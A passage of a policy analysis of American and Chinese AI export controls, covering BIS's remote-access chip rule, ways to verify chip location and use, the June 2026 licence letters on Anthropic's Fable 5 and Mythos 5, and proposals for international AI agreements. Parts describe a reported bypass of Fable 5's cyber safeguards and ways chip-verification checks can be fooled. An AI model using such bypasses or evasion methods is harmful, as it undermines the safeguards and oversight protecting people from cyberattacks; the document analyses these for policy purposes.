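The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. BIS attached the new requirement to the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The companies in question are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Officers review the applications case by case.

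According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips between its linked sites. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content also does not apply.

The requirement also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a data centre in Bangkok buys its chips to serve Thai banks and takes on a large Chinese customer two years later. It then needs a licence, even if a different company imported the chips. A licensing office normally judges a sale once, but under this rule it must keep judging how the chips are used for as long as they are in use.

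BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If BIS took its 2025 average of 62 days, a data centre would have to apply by 17 December, four weeks after the rule took effect. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS could still be reading objections to the threshold when operators have to comply with it.

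A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part, but it still needs a licence to rent a large number of those chips to a Chinese customer.

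### How many chips the threshold allows

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to about 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can make up to 757 H100s available to Chinese customers without a licence, which is about 95 servers at the usual eight chips per server. The limit is lower for more powerful chips, falling to 333 for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. If the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Alibaba were all H200s, they would be about 99 times the limit.

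The threshold measures only the computing power that the restricted customers can use, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. A Chinese company could also rent 757 from each of ten operators with unconnected sites, for a total of 7,570. It would struggle to train one large model across ten separate sites, but it could easily use them to run a finished model for its customers.

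BIS describes the rule as a restriction on overseas data centres, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary could get much the same computing power by renting. BIS argues that a company could use this power to train models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The argument from consistency is strong, because it makes little sense to refuse Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary 1,000 chips and then let it rent 1,000 from a nearby data centre.

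The industry's best objection is to BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable", and operators could reasonably have relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. This is a good argument against punishing operators for old contracts, but a weak one against requiring licences from now on.

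Operators also have to work out whether their sites are linked and whether to keep Chinese customers on separate equipment. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added together to be central issues in the public comments. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

The affected governments have been cautious. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), and Ang reports that Indonesia was asking companies how the rule might affect investment. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warned of damage to the region's reputation and its AI plans. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion,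 or lower their status in the American control system. In effect, the United States expects these governments to help police a rule they did not agree to, even though it could reduce investment in their countries.

The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted this rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen another BIS rule written outside the agency. BIS's officers will still have to decide which data centres are linked and which systems count as recommenders.

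### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could implement within about a year. They based the readiness ratings below on judgement, not tests, and they give a monetary cost for only one method.

| Method | Who does the work | Readiness | Cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location: trace a sample of chips through shipping and warehouse records | Office, exporter or auditor | Relatively established | Staff time, less with software | Forged documents; resales drop out of view |
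| Location: visit and check serial numbers | Office or auditor | Established | High, for labour and travel | Dummy servers and false labels |
| Location: watch through fixed cameras | Office or auditor | Relatively established | Below a visit, plus installation | Fake video |
| Location: direct the data centre's staff as they walk round with a camera | Office or auditor | Relatively established | Below a visit | Fake video or a staged site |
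| Location: demand the return of randomly chosen chips | Office, with the chip's owner | Novel | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Location: time the chip's replies to a known server | Chip, with its maker's servers | Novel | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Manipulated delays or a hacked server |
| User: investigate the buyer's owners and managers | Exporter or auditor | Established | Staff time or a screening service | Owners missing from the data |
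| User: audit the exporter's investigations | Auditor, then the office | Relatively established | Auditors, and officers for risky cases | Exporter leaves out a customer |
| Use: compare the stated use with the customer's business | Auditor | Relatively established | Auditors with local knowledge | A plausible front company |
| Use: add up the computing power each customer received | Cloud provider, then the office or an auditor | Novel | Accounts for each customer twice a year | Customer spreads work across providers |

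The auditors in the table would need accreditation from BIS, which has no system for granting it. Exporters could start checking sooner, but they would be investigating customers whose orders they want.

Visits and video don't reveal chips at undeclared sites. An officer who confirms that 5,000 chips are where the licence says they are learns nothing about another 5,000 that were sent elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in Iraq, where it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

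### Return requests and timed replies

Under the return method, BIS would keep a register of serial numbers and choose some at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. This would catch large diversions much more reliably than small ones. If an owner had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If it had sold only ten, the chance would be about 18%.

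Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be light because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study they cite, an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its advanced Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would lose four or five chips a year, so 20 requests would be more than four times the normal number of removals. Their argument is much stronger for a fleet of 20,000, which would lose about 90 chips a year to faults. BIS could detect the same proportion of missing chips in the larger fleet with the same sample size.

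Timing a chip's replies to a server takes less labour. Advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

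A slow response proves much less, because the chip may be far away or its owner may have routed the signal indirectly. Someone with a fast private line could also make a distant chip look closer if the verifier had assumed ordinary network delays. A 500-kilometre circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so BIS would need more servers to detect a move across the border. The chip cannot respond at all while it is in a crate or a warehouse.

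Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has described its software as opt-in, so it would not help against a smuggler unless BIS made its use a condition of the licence. A bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

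### Checking users and uses

Location checks do little to enforce the November rule on remote access, because customers can rent the chips remotely without moving them from their licensed location. BIS needs to know who is renting them. Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and declared affiliations. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the customer's ultimate owners, directors and subsidiaries, and screen them all against the American lists of restricted parties. This fits the rule well, because the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. But the screening works best before the sale, and a data centre can take on new customers every week after it.

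Cloud providers could report how much computing each customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the share of capacity the customer used. They wrote before the November rule, whose threshold depends on the combined performance of the chips available at one time, not on total use. A customer that rents 758 H100s for one month uses about as much computing as one that rents 63 for a year, but only the first crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. To enforce the rule, an auditor would need the largest number of chips available to restricted customers at any one time. Providers could get that number from the allocation logs they would use to calculate total use.

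The exclusion for recommender systems is harder to check. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not whether the customer used them to rank videos or train a language model. Comparing the stated use with the customer's business would not settle this for ByteDance, which does both. The cloud provider is best placed to find out, but it may have promised its customers not to look at their work, and it would lose the contract if BIS refused the licence.

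## Licensing access to AI models and their weights

A foreign customer that cannot buy or rent AI chips may still be able to use a model that someone else has trained. It can obtain the model's weights and run them on its own computers, or send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The United States has tried to license both. BIS put weights on its control list in January 2025 but never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two named models, then dropped the requirement 18 days later.

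### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations. The table combines the accounts in Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). "Closed" weights are those the developer has not published.

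| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and 18 allies | Licence exception for companies based there | Same exception; otherwise a presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap | Presumption of denial |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

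The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a government that gave security assurances. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against its country's cap. BIS had never set quotas by country. Its officers would have needed to keep a running total for each country, because whether an order fitted under the cap would depend on how much earlier orders had used.

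The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the first American control list entry for model weights. It covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, parameters meant any value learned during training. The count of operations included pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and all later training. BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to American controls.

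Training on this scale takes very many chips. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer achieved 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 97 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A file of model weights does not record how much computation was used to produce it, so an officer could not have confirmed the figure by examining the file and would have had to rely on the developer's own training records. For a chip, the officer has a data sheet and sometimes a laboratory test.

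### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In one version of the press release BIS "announced" the rule's rescission, and in another it "initiated" the rescission. The difference mattered because an agency cannot rescind a regulation by press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

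BIS sent a draft rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came in the 19 November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but kept the worldwide scope of its control on foreign-made chips.

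For 18 months, the American control list contained an entry for model weights that BIS had told its staff to ignore. A foreign licensing office that copied the list in that period would have adopted a control that the United States did not apply. Since the repeal, the list has had no entry specifically for weights.

### Testing the 10^26 threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed figures that show how the threshold would have worked in practice. Most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out that the figure includes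 later training, so the comparison with 4E091 is fair.

Anthropic could therefore have sent the weights of most of its new models abroad without a licence under 4E091, even if BIS had enforced the entry. It is less clear whether the entry would have covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models the government restricted in June. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that, since the claim was only about "most" models, both could have used more than 10^26 operations.

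Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects this lower threshold to add more Claude models than competitors' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving.

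A lower threshold would help for a while. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 a little over two years later. BIS could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary models that used computation less efficiently.

Training computation still has one advantage over direct measures of ability, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to test, though it is a poor way to decide which ones need a licence. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A control based on this loss alone would miss abilities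 gained in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

### The June 2026 letters

By early June 2026, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, which it built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter about both models, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

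Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not detail the government's security concern. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, writes that an American company had told senior officials about a way round the model's safeguards. The company was concerned that users could reach the model's unrestricted cybersecurity abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, two days after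 the letter, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It conceded that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and argued that recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

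Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in finding the problem minor, but others could test its main claim by giving the same codebase to GPT-5.5. The government had by then given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders had no comparable claim from officials to check. The dispute also resembles the trouble over the control on intrusion software, since defenders and attackers both ask models to find flaws in code.

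On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He didn't mention any change for Fable 5 in the letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5, the more capable model, therefore became available again first, though only to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. This order makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who could use the models, because it could vet a short list of partners but not Fable's public users.

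The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Bove (2026) reported that he wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

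The government used an export licence requirement to get a product withdrawn and then to negotiate its return. It settled the matter through letters and talks, without the usual application, interagency review and decision on each buyer. The main advantage was speed, because a 90-day procedure would have been far too slow if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared. But the government could have asked for the same commitments before cutting off users who had nothing to do with the bypass.

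### The dispute over legal authority

The Commerce Department cited two authorities in the first letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

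Neither fits the letter easily. The second depends on the country, but the letter applied worldwide and treated civilians the same as intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

To use either authority, the department also had to treat the model as an item under its jurisdiction. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, but the department did not identify anything for which Fable 5 was necessary. Even 4E091 had covered only a model's weights, and Anthropic was not sending its weights to customers.

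The remaining question was whether using a model over a network is an export. The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left chip rental outside the export rules. Those two opinions and another from 2011 also left remote use of software outside the rules if the customer received no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. A customer of Fable 5 received the model's answers, while the model stayed on the servers.

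The government's best argument may be that some of those answers are dangerous. Mayer Brown suggests reading the letter narrowly, as expressing BIS's concern with the models' offensive output rather than claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. Working exploit code could plausibly be controlled technology even if the model that wrote it stays in Virginia. This would justify controlling certain answers, but it is a weak basis for preventing a Canadian lawyer from using the model to summarise a contract.

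Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

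Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended without a ruling on that question, so BIS could send another developer a similar letter and face the same arguments.

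Congress could settle part of the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the export control statute. One of the bill's Senate sponsors said that existing law does not explicitly address such access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action as of June.

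Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power today. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control, because it has repealed the only entry that tried to define them.

### What an officer would need to know

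If Congress passed the act and a Brazilian bank applied to use a restricted model, a licensing officer would need to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and who would use it. The officer would need to weigh those answers differently if the bank wanted the model's weights.

| Question | Access over a network | Transfer of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the model do? | Test it with safeguards on and off | Test it with safeguards off |
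| Do the safeguards work? | Central to the decision | Of little value, since the holder may remove them |
| Who is the user? | Every person with a login | The recipient, and anyone who could steal the file |
| What happens afterwards? | The developer can monitor use and end access | Nobody can reliably recall a copy |

#### Testing capability

A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what a capability test involves. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

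The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those results would be the right evidence for assessing a transfer of weights, but they would overstate the risk in the bank's application, because the bank would use the model with its safeguards on.

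#### Judging safeguards

Safeguards are harder to test because the result depends on how much effort the tester makes. Anthropic reported that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, and that none had found a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. An officer who hears about a new bypass has to judge whether it is universal or narrow, and whether the abilities it unlocks are available elsewhere.

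Deciding which requests to block also requires judgement. In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic described training its filters to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. The filters also block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company can adjust the size of that margin. A developer could therefore change the product significantly after a licensing officer had approved it. A licence would need a condition on the safeguards, such as a minimum test score, and someone would have to repeat the test.

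#### Identifying users

After the June letter, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Most online services have no reason to collect this information. A payment card or an internet address suggests where someone is, but a French engineer in Boston is still a foreign person under American export rules. That changes if she becomes a permanent resident, so even a copy of her passport would not settle the question.

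Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a thousand of 100 million users needed an individual licence, BIS would receive 100,000 applications, more than three times the number it processed in 2025. BIS would have to use general licences and leave developers to screen their customers, as licensing offices already do for routine trade.

Network access to a model is easier to withdraw than the goods that officers usually license. A chemical reactor is out of reach once it has left port, but a developer can see how a customer uses its model and cut the customer off within minutes. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks. Access is also much easier to withdraw than weights, so an officer could reasonably accept more risk when approving it.

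#### Who had the expertise

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department like BIS, was the obvious place in the American government to find people who could test models. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and the British institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so some US officials already knew a good deal about them.

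It is unclear how much those testers contributed to the 12 June decision. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Mayer Brown's account mentions an official test of the reported bypass. Licensing officers know how to investigate a buyer, but BIS was already short of semiconductor specialists and had little reason before 2026 to employ people who break AI safeguards. Some proposals would have other bodies test models and the licensing office act on their findings.

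### Open weights

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to weights that the developer had published, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). This followed the usual American approach to published information, but it meant that a developer who would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one company in Brazil could have posted them online for everyone without one.

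Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a licensing office has no buyer to check, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on. The only practical time for a decision is before publication, when the officer would have to assume that every possible user will obtain the model. The officer would then be deciding whether the model is safe to release, which is a different job from judging a customer.

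The exemption also limits what a control on closed models can achieve. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and scheduled the release of its full weights for late July 2026. The joint assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. It scored 32% on the exploit test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. If a government refused a customer access to a closed model with similar abilities, this would inconvenience the customer, who could still get those abilities from the open model.

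The best closed models were still well ahead on the same tests, so a control on them could delay some attackers. How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up.

Controls may also push customers towards open models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to smaller countries as a hedge against losing access to American systems, though they warn that this option also carries political risk. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight would have good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and the most capable open models come from Chinese companies.

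### Encryption as a precedent

Governments tried to control the export of software long before AI models became valuable. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials generally allowed mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

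Computers soon became powerful enough to break encryption within the limit. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle machines to break a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit version in about eight days. By then strong encryption was also available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released PGP in 1991, and copies had spread overseas through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, his supporters published the source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

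President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had argued that licensing source code violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let companies sell encryption products of any strength to most foreign customers after a one-time technical review. Developers of freely published source code only had to notify the government.

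Technical progress makes numerical thresholds obsolete, whether they measure key length or training computation. The key length needed to protect anyone rose above 40 bits, while the computation needed to train a capable model fell below 10^26 operations. The one-time review is the more useful precedent. Specialists, including some at the National Security Agency, examined the product once, and the exporter could then sell it widely without a decision on each customer. An AI control could similarly require a test of the model and its safeguards before release and again after major changes.

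The comparison with encryption has limits. Anyone with a computer and some mathematics could write encryption software, but very few companies can train a frontier model, so a control on those companies is more likely to work than the control on encryption was. Encryption also has a well-defined function, which mainly protects its users, while testers keep finding new abilities in a model after its release. Bernstein's argument relied on the fact that people write and read source code to exchange ideas, and it would be harder to make for model weights, which nobody reads in that way.

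### China's controls on AI technology

China also controls AI exports, but its catalogue of restricted exports describes types of technology and sets no threshold for training computation. In August 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, so companies needed official permission to transfer it abroad. The United States was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the addition gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

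In October 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce announced that it would add 40 AI, biotechnology and solar power products to a list requiring registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The ministry would learn from registration who is exporting what, but this is a weaker power than refusing a licence.

Chinese companies have nevertheless continued to publish the weights of very capable models. If the ministry began to require permission for publication, foreign users could lose access to future versions but would keep the files they already had. The ministry could therefore do more than BIS to slow the spread of open models, but Chinese developers would lose the foreign users and influence they gain from publishing them.

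## Dividing the duties of an AI agreement between licensing offices and other bodies

Export licensing offices decide whether particular transactions may go ahead. An AI agreement would probably also oblige governments to track things that licences don't cover today, such as who owns the chips inside a country and how large a model a company plans to train. Several proposals from researchers would give licensing offices part of this work, but the proposals differ on how much the offices should decide for themselves.

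### Proposals that rely on export licensing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to pause the training of very large AI models by restricting access to chips. A multilateral council, which the G7, the OECD or the UN might convene, would set the technical thresholds for controlled chips, keep the control list current, classify buyers and decide how many chips they could receive. National export control agencies would then decide each licence application based on the chip, buyer, end use and quantity. The council would do the work that technical experts and diplomats now do in Vienna, and a licensing officer's job would stay much the same.

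The plan borrows from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The plan would make the rules binding, because governments and companies would have strong incentives to break voluntary ones.

Quotas for each buyer would be a bigger change than they seem, because licensing offices would have to tell each other about approvals, with names and quantities, before issuing licences. If the council let a cloud company buy 50,000 chips a year, and the company ordered 40,000 from the United States and 40,000 from Japan, each office would find its own order within the limit. Denial notifications would not reveal the excess, because neither office would have refused anything.

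In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat shared export controls as one of many tools for checking that governments keep their promises. Members would keep a common list of countries to which they restricted sales of chips and their main parts, so an exporter would in practice need an international body's permission. If fewer countries had chips, inspectors would need the cooperation of fewer governments. But if a government later decided to break the agreement, its own licensing office could hardly stop it.

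A later draft treaty from the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would leave national offices much less to decide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Governments would have to give an international technical body 14 days' notice before anyone transferred AI chips, even within one country, and the body would have to approve the transfer. A national licensing office would mostly prepare files for that body to decide on.

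To address slow list changes, the draft treaty would let the head of the technical body alter a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and any council member could veto it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor whether states met them. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. Licensing officers already do something similar for nuclear trigger-list items when they check whether the recipient state has safeguards in force. They would still have to assess each buyer, because a company in a compliant state could be dishonest.

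Belfield expects states to join because they want chips, and because chips become outdated too quickly for anyone to rely on a stockpile. In 2024, he described American controls as cutting China off from advanced chips entirely, so the agreement would have offered China a way to regain access. BIS has since licensed large sales to Chinese buyers without requiring China to regulate AI development. A government that can get chips without accepting inspections has less reason to join the agreement.

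### Importers, Taiwan and China

Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all buy AI chips, but none belongs to any of the four supplier regimes. If the exporters alone wrote an AI agreement, these countries would have to follow rules they had no part in making. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call his agreement unfair, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for letting some states have a dangerous capability while forbidding it to others. He expects the Gulf importers in particular to resent it.

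Importers could be full members of an AI agreement because they would have duties that exporters cannot perform. An office in Abu Dhabi, for example, could confirm that chips had arrived and report when their owner resold them. In return, Belfield proposes that the international agency promote research and share access to AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. It is unclear how much that would be worth to a country that can already afford the chips.

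Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could probably not sign a treaty that included China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

China's place in an agreement depends on the proposal. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and the Chinese licensing office would have no part in an agency of allies. The draft treaty would not work without China, and the Ministry of Commerce would be the natural counterpart to BIS. The ministry already has the legal power it would need, but American negotiators would want evidence that it refused licences when the agreement required it to.

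The two offices would also have different workloads. American companies design most of the leading chips and keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies import chips and publish the most capable open models. A duty to license chips would therefore fall mainly on BIS, and a duty to control the publication of model weights would fall mainly on the Chinese ministry. Each government might see the other's duty as more urgent.

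### Six duties compared

The table sets out what a typical licensing office could contribute to six possible duties. The last column is a judgement about which body should lead each one.

| Duty | Does it cross a border? | What the office has | What it would need | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License chip exports | Yes | Legal power, a control list, experience of judging buyers | Other countries' approvals for the same buyer; more chip specialists | Licensing office |
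| Register chip holdings | Only when chips move abroad | Export records and a few inventories | A law that covers domestic owners; records of domestic sales | Licensing office, under a new law |
| Collect reports of large training runs | No | Experience of handling company secrets | A new law; staff who can check training records | AI authority or safety institute |
| Control transfers of weights | Yes, if the recipient is abroad | Power over technology exports; experience of judging recipients | A workable definition of the models covered; test results | Licensing office, with a safety institute |
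| Control remote access | The service does, but the chips and weights stay where they are | In the United States, power over how buyers use exported chips | Clear power over access to models; customer records from providers | Licensing office, with providers and auditors |
| Test models before release | No | Very little | Legal power, access to the model, specialist testers | Safety institute |

### Chip exports and chip registers

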